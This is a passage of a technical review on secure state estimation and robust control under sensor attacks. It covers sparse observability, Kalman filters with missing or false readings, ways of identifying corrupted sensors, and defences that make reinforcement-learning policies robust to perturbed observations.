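| 5 | A | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The readings are identical in both cases, so any algorithm must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. In general, a set of *p* sensors that measure the same quantity can tolerate *s* corrupted sensors only if *p* is at least 2*s* + 1.

The median still works when noise makes the uncorrupted sensors disagree. With three sensors, one of them corrupted, the median never falls outside the range of the two uncorrupted readings. If the uncorrupted sensors have a noise variance of 2, as in the random walk, a corrupted sensor that always reports a huge value raises the median by 0.8 units on average, and no other false value can raise it more.

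For sensors that measure different quantities, the general condition uses the idea of observability. A system is observable if noise-free readings over time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system *s*-sparse observable if it remains observable after the removal of any *s* sensors. They prove that the state can be recovered despite attacks on up to *s* sensors if and only if the system is 2*s*-sparse observable. The proof has two directions:

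1. Suppose two different states could both explain the readings, each with at most *s* liars. Together the two explanations accuse at most 2*s* sensors. All the other sensors agree with both states, so they cannot distinguish them, and the system is not observable without the accused sensors.
2. Suppose instead that removing some 2*s* sensors leaves two states that the others cannot distinguish. Divide the removed sensors into two halves. In the first state, the attacker makes one half report what it would report in the second state. In the second state, the attacker makes the other half report what it would report in the first. The readings are the same in both cases.

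A guarantee therefore depends on more than the number of sensors. Suppose a vehicle has two position sensors and a speedometer, and one of the three may be corrupted. If the position sensors differ by a constant 5 metres, the speedometer reading is consistent with both, so it cannot show which one is wrong. Removing both position sensors leaves the position unobservable, so the system is not 2-sparse observable. Adding a third position sensor would make it so.

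*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that a system with randomly chosen matrices can, with probability 1, tolerate the largest possible number of attacked sensors, which is just under half. Engineered systems are not random, and exceptions like the vehicle are common. The result also assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays the same over the estimation period, which is reasonable if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.

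These theorems guarantee exact recovery if the uncorrupted sensors have no noise. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition of sparse observability to nonlinear systems.

### The difficulty of finding the liars

The most capable method looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Even checking whether a system is sparse observable is intractable in general. Testing every subset of 35 sensors would take about 34 billion checks.

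Fawzi and colleagues minimise the total size of the sensor errors instead of the number of corrupted sensors, which turns the search into a convex problem that standard software can solve. When all the sensors measure the same quantity once, the solution is the median of their readings. But the convex method can fail where the full search succeeds. Suppose the true state is 0, two uncorrupted sensors measure the state itself, and a third, which measures three times the state, is corrupted to read 3. A state of 0 requires one error of size 3. A state of 1 requires two errors of size 1, which is a smaller total, so the convex method wrongly chooses 1.

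In a simulated system with 20 sensors and 25 state variables, the convex method recovered the state in every trial with up to five attacked sensors, while the theoretical limit is nine. In a model of a power network with 35 sensors, it always succeeded with up to four attacked sensors and more than 90% of the time with up to 12. The attacked sensors were chosen at random, and Fawzi and colleagues exempted one sensor that the network cannot do without. An attacker who chose the sensors and values carefully could do more damage with the same number of sensors.

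Mao and colleagues show that the state can be found in polynomial time if, for each eigenvalue of the system, at least 2*s* + 1 sensors can each determine the part of the state that belongs to it. In many systems, each eigenvalue has only one independent eigenvector. For these systems, this condition is equivalent to sparse observability, so whenever the state can be recovered, it can be recovered in polynomial time. The hard cases in the NP-hardness proof are systems whose state never changes, so every direction has the same eigenvalue and the dynamics don't help separate them.

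### What a bounded influence function adds

WoLF's bounded influence function covers only one false reading at a time, but it needs little computation and no extra sensors. To cover many false readings together, the theorems above need stronger assumptions or much more computation.

Whether small influences add up depends on how far good readings move the filter's estimate when it is already wrong. In the random walk, each false reading can move the Huber-type filter's estimate by at most 1.14 units. When the estimate is far off, each good reading moves it back by the same 1.14. If fewer than half the readings are false, and they occur at random times, the good readings outweigh the false ones on average and the error cannot keep growing. WoLF gives good readings less weight the further off its estimate is, so this argument does not apply to it, even though a single extreme reading moves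 its estimate less.

With one sensor and no limit on how long the attack lasts, none of these filters can stop the stealthy attacks described earlier.

### From estimation error to control loss

If the state of a linear system can be recovered exactly despite *q* corrupted sensors, a standard controller can act on the recovered state as if there were no attack. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that, conversely, the state can be recovered from the readings if some controller can bring it to zero fast enough despite *q* corrupted sensors.

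In the proof, an attack can make a nonzero starting state produce the same readings as a starting state of zero. The controller must therefore take the same actions in both cases. If the state is zero, those actions must keep it there. The nonzero state then evolves as if there were no controller, so it cannot shrink faster than the system's own dynamics allow. The result depends on requiring a fast enough decay, because a system that settles by itself does so without sensors.

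A learned policy is usually nonlinear, so a small error in the estimate can cause a large error in the action. Suppose a policy for the random walk moves the point 10 units right when the estimate is below 0 and 10 units left when it is above. If the true position is 0.05 and the estimate is −0.05, the point moves right instead of left and ends up 20 units from where the correct action would have put it. A smaller estimation error would cause the same 20-unit displacement as long as the estimate stayed below 0.

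It helps to limit how fast the actions can change with the estimate. A policy has a Lipschitz constant *k* if changing the estimate by one unit never changes the action by more than *k* units. An estimation error of at most E then changes the action by at most *k*E. The effect on the system also depends on whether the loop corrects past mistakes. Suppose one unit of action moves the state by at most B units, and that with perfect estimates, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks to at most a fraction *a* of its previous value at each step. The distance *d* between the actual trajectory and the one with perfect estimates then satisfies

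- dₜ₊₁ ≤ a dₜ + B k E

If both trajectories start from the same state, *d* never exceeds BkE/(1 − a). For a policy that moves the random walk's point back by half the estimate, *a* and *k* are both 0.5 and B is 1. An estimation error of at most 2 therefore cannot displace the point by more than 2. If *a* were 1, the mistakes could add up indefinitely, even if the policy responded only weakly to the estimate.

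The cost must also change gradually with the state. In the earlier example, it changes abruptly near the drop, so the policy needs a safety margin at least as wide as the bound on *d*.

This calculation also needs a limit on the error at every step, which most of the guarantees do not provide. Zhang, Lee and colleagues bound an expected squared error, and the excess risk in Chen and colleagues' theorem is an average over time. An average squared error of 1 over 100 steps could mean perfect estimates at 99 steps and an error of 10 at the remaining one, which could be when the vehicle passes an obstacle. With Gaussian noise, a limit on every error can hold only with high probability, even without an attacker.

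A small Lipschitz constant also makes a policy less responsive. Its actions change only gradually with the estimate, so it cannot switch from cruising to full braking when an obstacle comes slightly closer and has to start braking earlier.

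## What happens when an attack lasts, and can the bad sensor be found?

A filter that resists a single bad reading can still fail when a sensor is wrong for several seconds. It may gradually accept the false readings, or it may keep rejecting them and rely on its model, whose predictions get worse over time. A better response is to identify the corrupted sensor and continue with the others, if the state can still be determined from them.

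### A constant offset in the random walk

Suppose the point in the random walk stays at 0, the settled filter's estimate is also 0, and an attacker then starts adding 10 to every reading from an otherwise perfect sensor. The table shows the estimate under four filters: the standard one, WoLF with the smooth weight and c = 2, the ordinary 99% gate, and WoLF's hard threshold, which compares a residual with R alone.

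| False readings so far | Standard | WoLF, smooth | Gate | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.75 | 0 |

The standard filter absorbs 50% of the offset after one reading, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. Smooth weighting resists the offset for longer, but after ten readings it has absorbed 93%.

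WoLF's resistance fades for two reasons. First, as the estimate moves towards the false readings, the residual shrinks, so the filter discounts them less. Second, each discounted reading adds little precision, so the predicted variance climbs from 2 to 5.3 over the first six readings, which gives later readings more influence. At the eighth reading the gain is 0.34, about nine times its value at the first. Had the variance stayed at 2, the gain for the same residual would be 0.18.

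With one sensor, a constant offset of 10 and a real jump of 10 produce identical readings, so any filter that eventually follows the jump will also follow the offset. A controller that keeps the estimate at 0 would then hold the real point at −10.

The gate rejects 12 false readings and accepts the thirteenth. By then the predicted variance is 14 and the gain is 0.875, so this one reading moves the estimate by 8.75 units. The hard threshold never widens, so it rejects the false readings as long as the point stays near 0. But a real random walk drifts, and when the point reaches about −5, the false reading is about 5, just inside the threshold. The filter's variance is by then so large that the estimate moves almost all the way to the false reading.

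Some practical filters also limit how long they will reject a sensor. *使用 ecl EKF*, an older guide to the navigation filter in the PX4 drone autopilot, explains that if the filter rejects readings for long enough, it may try to reset its state to match the sensor. This is sensible when the filter has locked out a good sensor, but during an attack it would let the attacker control the estimate.

### Why prediction alone drifts

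Without readings, the random-walk filter keeps its last estimate while the real point moves away by one random step at a time. Its error variance is 1 at the start and n + 1 after n missed readings. A standard filter that has fully absorbed an offset of 10 has a mean squared error of 10² + 1 = 101, and a filter that rejects every reading reaches the same error after 100 steps. At 50 readings a second, rejecting the false readings is better for only about two seconds. For an offset of 3, the two errors are equal after nine steps.

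The drift also depends on the system's dynamics. If each step multiplies the state by F, a typical error after 50 missed readings is 2.3 units for F = 0.9, 7.1 for F = 1 and about 280 for F = 1.1.

In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) study how many readings a filter can lose before its error becomes unbounded. They treat a missing reading as one with infinite noise variance, which makes the gain zero and leaves only the prediction. They assume that each reading arrives independently with probability λ. For an unstable system, they prove that the average error variance stays bounded if λ is above a critical value and can grow without limit otherwise.

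The critical rate is at least

- 1 − 1/α²

where α is the magnitude of the system's largest eigenvalue. The formula is exact if the system has only one unstable mode, or if the matrix H is invertible. In one dimension the reason is easy to see:

1. One reading brings the error variance below R, however large it was before.
2. Each missed reading then multiplies the variance by at least α².
3. A run of n missed readings has a probability proportional to (1 − λ)ⁿ, so its contribution to the average is proportional to ((1 − λ)α²)ⁿ.
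4. These contributions have a finite sum only if (1 − λ)α² is less than 1.

For F = 1.1 the critical rate is 17%, and for F = 2 it is 75%. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated one example with α = 1.25, where the critical rate is 36%. The estimation error grew dramatically when 30% of the readings arrived, but not when 40% did.

The critical rate depends on which error is averaged. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) notes that the average squared error and the average absolute error have different critical rates. Repeating the argument above with α instead of α² gives a rate of 20% for the absolute error when α is 1.25. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, a later paper with the same main title, show that the error covariance settles into a stable distribution at any arrival rate above zero. Below the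 critical rate, that distribution has no finite mean because rare, very long gaps dominate the average.

An attacker can choose when the gaps occur and how long they last. For a thin pole one metre long, balanced upright on a fixed pivot and measured 200 times a second, the formula implies that the filter would need fewer than 4% of the readings if the losses were random. But an error in the predicted angle grows about 23-fold during a one-second gap and, while the angle stays small, about 50,000-fold in three seconds. A filter that correctly rejects every reading during a three-second attack would still lose track of the pole.

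### Interrupted detections on two drones

A learned perception system gives an attacker another way to create gaps in the filter's readings. The filter receives no position reading if a doctored image makes an object detector misclassify a landmark, and a false one if the image makes the detector draw the box in the wrong place.

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, tested both effects in 16 experiments with two small quadrotors. Each drone found its position relative to a ground vehicle by detecting the vehicle in its camera image, and the two drones had to stay 0.9 metres apart. A Kalman filter combined the detections with uncorrupted velocity readings. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani corrupted only the second drone's detections, and generated the errors directly instead of attacking the images.

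In the first set of experiments, the detector lost the vehicle at random. The table compares scattered losses with losses in longer runs. The error is the root mean square error in the drones' relative position, in metres. The uncertainty is the size of the filter's covariance, summed over 1,000 steps.

| Chance of loss | Error, scattered | Error, longer runs | Uncertainty, scattered | Uncertainty, longer runs |
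|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | – | 41 | – |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 57 | 88 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 75 | 213 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 232 | 586 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.32 | 1,985 | 3,613 |

The drones still performed well after losing 80% of the detections, probably because the velocity readings kept the position estimate from drifting quickly. At the same loss rate, longer gaps always increased the filter's uncertainty. They did not always increase the actual error, but each figure comes from a single flight.

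False detections were harder to notice. In the second set of experiments, the detector produced ten misplaced boxes around the vehicle, each with a higher confidence score than the genuine detection. The error rose to between 0.12 and 0.25 metres, while the summed uncertainty stayed between 40 and 46, about the same as with no attack. In one flight, the step that matches boxes to the tracked vehicle failed after about 11 seconds, and the formation drifted badly. A policy that monitors the filter's variance would therefore get a warning about missing detections but hardly any about false ones.

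Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani leave the stability theory for this system open. Many existing proofs do not cover position and velocity models like this one when an attacker causes the gaps.

### Software sensors and learned predictors

Earlier work on recovery aimed to make the prediction accurate enough to replace the sensor for a while. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of each vehicle and its controller to logs of normal operation. Their program converts the model's predicted state into the reading each physical sensor should give, and they call this prediction a software sensor.

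The program adds up the difference between each real sensor and its software counterpart over a short window, 0.575 seconds on one drone. If the total passes a threshold, the program sends the controller the software reading instead. It switches back to the real sensor after the difference has stayed small for long enough. In normal operation, the program resets the model to the real readings at the start of every window to remove accumulated drift. It also uses the average error in the last window as an estimate of outside forces such as wind.

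Because each sensor has its own software replacement, the method can work even when an attacker controls most sensors of one kind. When two of a drone's three gyroscopes were corrupted, majority voting failed, but the software sensors kept the drone flying. In another test, a false satellite position 20 metres to one side pulled the unprotected drone off its square course, while the protected drone deviated only slightly.

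Recovery lasted at least 10 seconds in most cases, but only about 3 seconds when the attack covered all the gyroscopes. It lasted longer when accelerometers and magnetometers were also used to estimate the drone's angle. Choi and colleagues aimed to prevent an immediate crash and leave time for an emergency landing or a human pilot to take over. They cite studies in which people took 3 to 7 seconds to take over a highly automated vehicle. They do not claim that a software sensor can replace a real one for long.

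A slow attack on a real ground rover showed a second limit. The attacker added a small error to the satellite position while the rover drove straight, and the rover gradually moved off course without triggering the switch to the software sensor. The attacker could not predict the next sharp turn, so the false readings stopped matching the rover's motion when it turned, and the program replaced them. This stopped the drift but could not undo it, because the regular resets had presumably copied part of the false position into the model and the software sensor started from the wrong place.

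*Recovery-by-Learning* (Akowuah, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by keeping recent readings separate from trusted ones. The system holds each new reading in a detection window, whose length equals the time the alarm needs to notice an attack. If no alarm occurs in that time, the reading moves to a second window of trusted history. After an alarm, a neural network uses only the trusted history to predict what the sensors should now report.

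The network learns how different sensors move together, such as wheel speed and engine speed, so nobody has to write down the vehicle's dynamics. In the one attack that Akowuah and colleagues simulated, a rover's speed sensor read 4 metres per second too low. The controller sped the rover up from 5 to about 9 metres per second, and the learned predictions brought it back to 5. The system assumes that a separate detector raises the alarm after a known delay. If a slow attack escaped the detector for longer than the detection window, its false readings would still enter the trusted history.

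### Working out which sensor is corrupted

Discarding all the readings after an alarm wastes the ones that are still good. According to the PX4 documentation, a single filter is protected against faults such as a loss of data, but not against sensor errors beyond what the filter and controller can compensate for. Running several filters, each on different sensors, protects against a wider range of faults, because a bad sensor then corrupts only some of the estimates.

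*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, by Andersson and Dán, goes further and calculates the probability that each sensor is under attack. The test system is a cart that has to balance a pole. Its state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and it has three sensors:

- A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and velocity.
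- A camera measures the cart's position and the pole's angle.
- An inertial sensor measures the cart's acceleration and the pole's angular velocity.

A program first combines the sensor readings into one value for each part of the state, and an extended Kalman filter then uses these values. An alarm on the position could therefore come from either the encoder or the camera. Andersson and Dán use a graph to link each sensor to the parts of the state it affects. They treat a part as corrupted if any sensor linked to it is under attack.

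The detector raises a separate alarm for each part of the state. Bayes' rule then uses these alarms and the graph to calculate the probability that each sensor is under attack. For example, suppose each sensor has a 10% chance of being under attack, and the detector raises an alarm 70% of the time for a corrupted part and 5% of the time for a clean one. Suppose also that the camera is the only sensor that affects the angle, and the inertial sensor is the only one that affects the angular velocity. If alarms sound for the position and the cart's velocity but not for the angle or angular velocity, the probability of an attack rises to 91% for the encoder, because it is the only sensor that affects both parts with alarms. The probability falls to 6% for each of the other sensors.

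The actual method also accounts for one alarm making another more likely at the next step, and for uncertainty about how often the detector misses an attack. When the probability for a sensor becomes high enough, the system disables it and recalculates the estimate from a buffer of past readings without that sensor's data. This removes errors that the filter had already absorbed.

### Probing for an answer

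Sometimes the alarms leave two explanations about equally likely. Andersson and Dán's system can then choose an action that helps to tell them apart:

1. It reruns the filter on the stored readings without the suspect sensor, which gives a second estimate of the state.
2. It predicts the next residual under each estimate, for every force it could apply to the cart.
3. It applies the force that makes the two predictions differ most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The force must keep the system safe under both estimates.
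4. It checks which prediction fits the next reading better and updates the probability of an attack.

Probing works here because the system is nonlinear. A push affects an upright pole differently from a leaning one, so if the two estimates give different angles, they also predict different effects from the push. If the effect of an action did not depend on the state, the push would shift both predictions equally and would not help tell the estimates apart. This agrees with Miao and colleagues' result that a known test signal does not help detect hidden offsets in a linear system.

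A probe can also disturb the task, so the system uses one only when the probability of an attack lies between two limits. Andersson and Dán justify this rule with a simplified problem, in which an agent chooses at each step between an inaccurate test with a small penalty and an accurate test with a larger one. When the agent is already nearly certain, even the accurate test cannot change its decision, so the test has no immediate benefit. They prove that the probabilities at which the accurate test's immediate benefit outweighs its penalty form a single range, if there are any, and that the best long-term policy always uses the accurate test in that range. The policy may also use it outside the range, because a better answer now helps later decisions.

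### The cart-pole experiment

Each simulation lasted 10 seconds, with 200 time steps a second, and counted as a failure if the pole fell. Andersson and Dán ran 50 simulations of each scenario. In the simplest, the attacker added 0.5 to the encoder's position and velocity for a set time. The other two scenarios involved several sensors:

| Scenario | Encoder | Inertial sensor | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
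| Two sensors | 3 to 6 s | 4 to 7 s | No attack |
| Three sensors | 3 to 4 s | 4 to 6 s | 6 to 7 s |

Andersson and Dán compared two versions of their method, one that probes and one that only interprets alarms, with five alternatives: no defence, WoLF with each of its three weight functions, and a prediction-only method that ignored every sensor after an alarm. The setup favoured the alternatives, because they tuned each version of WoLF separately for each attack and told the prediction-only method exactly when the attack ended.

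Without an attack, none of the methods failed, and excluding sensors did not make control worse. When the encoder attack lasted half a second, some of the five alternatives still kept the pole up, but all five failed in every simulation of the longer attacks. Both versions of the new method failed significantly less often than the alternatives in every attack scenario.

Andersson and Dán attribute the failures to drift, because WoLF relies mostly on predictions when it gives the readings little weight, as does the prediction-only method. Judging by the random walk, the smooth versions of WoLF may also have failed partly because their estimates gradually shifted toward the offset over the 600 false readings in a three-second attack. WoLF's usual single weight for the whole reading was probably another handicap. The experiment did not include the variant with a separate weight for each component,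 which would have been a closer competitor.

Probing helped most when more than one sensor was under attack. In the two-sensor scenario, the encoder attack ended after 6 seconds while the attack on the inertial sensor continued. Both sensors affect the velocity estimate, so the passive version kept flagging the encoder as corrupted. The probing version stopped flagging it sooner and could use its readings again.

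These results are strong evidence that finding the bad sensor matters more than careful weighting in a long attack, but only for the kind of attack tested. The attacker corrupted only one sensor at a time in the three-sensor scenario, and the camera stayed reliable throughout the two-sensor scenario. The offsets were also fixed in advance, not adapted to avoid alarms or to make an uncorrupted sensor look corrupted. If an attack never triggers the detector, the alarms provide no reason to suspect or probe the sensor.

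The controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, not a learned policy. A neural network might respond differently to the sudden change in the estimate when the system drops a sensor, and to the noisier estimates that follow. One alternative is to learn the estimator and the policy together. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a drone's policy with an encoder that is given information about the attacks, then trains a second encoder to reproduce the first encoder's output from past sensor data alone.

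### Probes that the attacker does not know about

Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, consider a much better informed attacker, who knows the system, the controller and the alarm threshold. The attacker simulates the system and sends readings that match the simulation, so the alarm does not go off. The defence adds small extra actions that the simulation does not include, so the false readings do not show the real system's response to them.

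The method needs some sensors that the defender knows are secure. Their readings, together with the model and fixed limits on the noise, give a set of possible states of the system, and this set determines which readings are possible for each suspect sensor. Suppose the secure sensors place a vehicle between −3 and 3, and a suspect sensor has an error of at most 1. Any reading from −4 to 4 is then possible, so a false reading of 2 would go undetected. If an extra push moves the vehicle by 7 units, the possible readings run from 3 to 11, and a false reading that stays at 2 reveals the attack.

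Unlike Andersson and Dán's probes, those of Tian and colleagues also work in a linear system. The attacker replaces the real response with a simulated one, whereas an attacker who adds an offset to the genuine reading passes the response on unchanged. Tian and colleagues choose each push to separate the real and simulated readings as much as possible, within a limit on the push's size. They do this for every combination of suspect sensors that might be corrupted (eight for three sensors) and drop combinations as they identify bad sensors. They tested the method on a simulated drone with attacks on its satellite positioning and lidar.

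This works only if the push stays secret. An attacker who follows and tracks the vehicle, as in the FusionRipper study, could see the vehicle move and update the simulation. The defender would then have to detect the attack before the attacker corrected the false readings.

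## Is it better to clean the readings or to train the policy against attack?

The best results so far come from doing both. An estimator removes as much of the corruption as it can, and training prepares the policy for the errors that remain. Most studies use neural networks to clean the readings, but few compare them with a Kalman filter, so there is little evidence on which cleans the readings better.

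### A false reading chosen against the policy

The first section described an adversary who slightly misreports the state at every step. Zhang and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to an ordinary decision process, a set B(s) of the states that the adversary may report when the true state is s. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The adversary reports ν(s), a member of B(s).
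2. The policy chooses an action a with probability π(a | ν(s)).
3. The system moves to its next state with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends on the true state.

The adversary's rule, ν, is the one that reduces the policy's reward the most, so it changes whenever the designer changes the policy. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) points out that if ν were fixed, the problem would be an ordinary partially observable process, in which the reading probabilities are fixed.

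No choice of noise covariance R is therefore correct for a Kalman filter. Suppose an attacker can change each reading in the random walk by up to 1 unit. If the changes alternate between +1 and −1, they shift the settled filter's estimate by only a third of a unit. If every change is +1, the estimate ends up one unit off, just like the raw reading. An attacker who knows about the filter would choose the constant change. A larger R would only make the estimate take longer to reach that error.

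For a fixed policy, the worst possible damage can be calculated. Zhang and colleagues show that repeating the following update converges to the policy's value under the strongest adversary:

- V(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less.

Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with an adversary that alters the readings, where a randomized policy beats every deterministic one and no policy that uses only the current reading is best in all states. The adversary can make two states look alike, and an action that is good in one may be bad in the other.

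### Penalising changes in the action

If a small change in the reading hardly changes the action, the adversary can do little harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss in value is at most

- α × the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all s and all ŝ in B(s)

The total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.5%, which makes it more useful as a reason to keep the distance small than as a guarantee.

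To do this, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective. For a policy that draws its action from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, the penalty is

- ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The sum runs over the states visited in training. The maximum can come from a gradient search or from an upper bound computed through the layers of the network. The upper bound also provides certificates, which guarantee that no permitted change to a given reading can alter the action by more than a stated amount.

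The next table shows the 2020 results for three simulated robots that must move forward without falling. The attack limit applies to every component of the normalised state. Each attacked score is the lowest from five attacks, and the penalised policies used the gradient search.

| Robot | Attack limit | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Penalised, clean | Penalised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
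| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Random changes within the same limit reduced the standard hopper's score by 8%, compared with 77% for the worst attack. A defence that copes with random noise of a given size may therefore still fail against an attack of the same size.

Attacking the policy during training, without otherwise changing how it was trained, worked badly. A hopper trained with attacks on half its steps scored only 174 even without an attack. Later forms of adversarial training, which alternate between training the attacker and training the policy, did much better.

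Zhang and colleagues also tested the Atari game Pong, in which the policy acts on images. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range cut a standard network's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. Two penalised networks kept the perfect score. The certification software could not guarantee any action for one of them, so a policy can withstand every attack tried on it without any proof that it is robust.

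### What smoothing certifies

Policy smoothing provides a proof about a whole run. The controller deliberately adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy uses it, which makes small false changes hard to distinguish from the noise. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks. Then its probability of success under attack is at least

- Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

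where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and D is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the run. The guarantee holds even if the attacker adapts to what happens during the run.

With p = 0.95 and σ = 1, changing 100 readings by 0.1 each gives D = 1 and a guaranteed success rate of 74%. Changing 400 readings by 0.1 each gives D = 2 and a guarantee of only 36%. The certificate weakens as an attack goes on, and it gives no useful guarantee when a satellite position is 20 metres off. A larger σ reduces the effect of an attack but usually lowers p, because the added noise makes the task harder.

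### Detecting and removing the attack

Retraining a policy is expensive, and attacking a real robot during training can damage it. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) leave the trained policy unchanged and put two recurrent networks in front of it.

The detector learns to reproduce sequences of normal readings. It reports an attack if its output differs from the latest reading by more than a threshold in any component. This is similar to a gate, which flags a reading when its residual is too large. The denoiser then replaces the reading with an estimate of the true one, based on the readings so far. To train it, Xiong and colleagues recorded normal runs and applied attacks to the recordings afterwards, so they did not have to run a robot under attack.

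The tests covered five simulated robots, with two learned policies each, under four kinds of attack with limits from 0.075 to 0.15. The denoiser had seen only two of the four kinds in training, but it worked about as well on the other two. With one of the policies, an attacker trained to minimise the reward reduced the humanoid's score to 585, and the defence raised it to 5,130. One of the two attacks used in training changes the reading to move the policy's action as far as possible. Under that attack, the denoiser's average error was between 15% and 41% of the largest permitted change, so it removed much of the corruption but not all.

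Xiong and colleagues compared cleaning the readings with ATLA, an adversarial training method that trains the policy and an attacker in turn. Under attack, the policies with cleaned readings had a higher average score in six of ten cases and a higher worst score in five, so the two methods were about equally effective. Without an attack, the policies with cleaned readings kept between 91% and 100% of their original reward and lost less than the adversarially trained ones.

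Xiong and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the detector and denoiser. The reward fell by up to a further 28%, but it rose in more than half of the 40 tests, by as much as 63%. An attacker who knows more can always fall back on the original attack, so these increases show that the search for informed attacks was not very effective, and a better search might find more damaging ones.

### Keeping a set of possible states

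A method by Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, uses the same cycle of prediction and correction as a Kalman filter, but without probabilities. It keeps a set M of all the states the system could be in:

1. Predict: replace M with every state the system could reach from M in one step, given the action.
2. Correct: keep only the states close enough to the new reading for the attacker to have changed one into the other.

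Suppose a point moves by at most 1 unit per step and an attacker can change a reading by at most 3. After a first reading of 0, the point must be between −3 and 3, and one step later between −4 and 4. A second reading of 5 puts it between 2 and 8. Only positions from 2 to 4 fit both ranges, so the range of possible positions is now 2 units wide, down from 6 after the first reading.

If the limits are right, the true state always stays in the set, whatever the attacker does. But the method needs a limit on how far the system can move. In the random walk with Gaussian steps, every position is reachable in one step with some small probability, so the prediction never excludes any position.

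The policy then chooses the action with the best worst-case value over the set:

- a = argmax over a of min over s in M of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s. If braking is worth 5 in every possible state, and driving on is worth 10 in most of them but −100 in one, the policy brakes.

Exact sets are impractical when the state has many components, so Sun and Zheng use a learned particle filter that produces a handful of likely states. For images they use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps. It is trained on clean game images and turns an altered image into one that could occur in the game.

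The table gives average scores over ten episodes. In a simulated grid world, the agent had to find gold and avoid a bomb. The attack there used gradients, and its larger limit was 0.5. In Pong, the attacker was trained, and the largest limit was 15/255 per pixel.

| Method | Grid world, attacked | Pong, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | −53 | −21 |
| Penalised network | −100 | −20 |
| Worst-case choice only | −71 | −21 |
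| State estimation only | 46 | 18.8 |
| Both | 176 | 19.3 |

In the grid world, neither cleaning the readings nor training the policy against attack was enough alone. In Pong, almost all of the benefit came from cleaning the images. This was easy for the diffusion model because an image with altered pixels rarely looks like a real game image. Sun and Zheng point out that an attacker who changed the content of the image, such as the position of the ball, would be harder to stop. They also leave open how much damage an attacker could do by manipulating the set of possible states.

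Without an attack, the diffusion version that took more steps scored 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong and 28.8 instead of 34 in Freeway. A faster version lost less, scoring 20.8 and 31.2. Diffusion also slows the controller, possibly too much for a fast vehicle.

### Asking which state the attacker would hide

Always planning for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. Belaire and colleagues instead weight the possible states by how much an attacker would gain from hiding them. Their adversarial counterfactual error is the value that a policy would have without an attack minus its value under attack. The training objective uses a simpler quantity δ, which adds up over time the difference between two rewards, the reward for the action in the reported state and its average over the possible true states:

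- δ(sₒ) = R(sₒ, a) − R(b, a) + γ × the expected δ at the next reading

Here sₒ is the reported state, a is the policy's action, and b is the set of weights on the possible true states. The policy is trained to increase the ordinary reward while keeping δ small, and a constant sets the balance between the two.

In the simpler version, the weight of a candidate state s is proportional to the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's actions at s and at the reported state sₒ. Suppose there are two candidates. At the first, the policy would act as it does at sₒ, so the divergence is 0. At the second, its action would differ by two standard deviations, so the divergence is 2. The weights are then 12% and 88%. They assume an attack, so they are not realistic probabilities when there is none. A Kalman filter would weight the candidates by how well each one fits the prediction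 and the reading.

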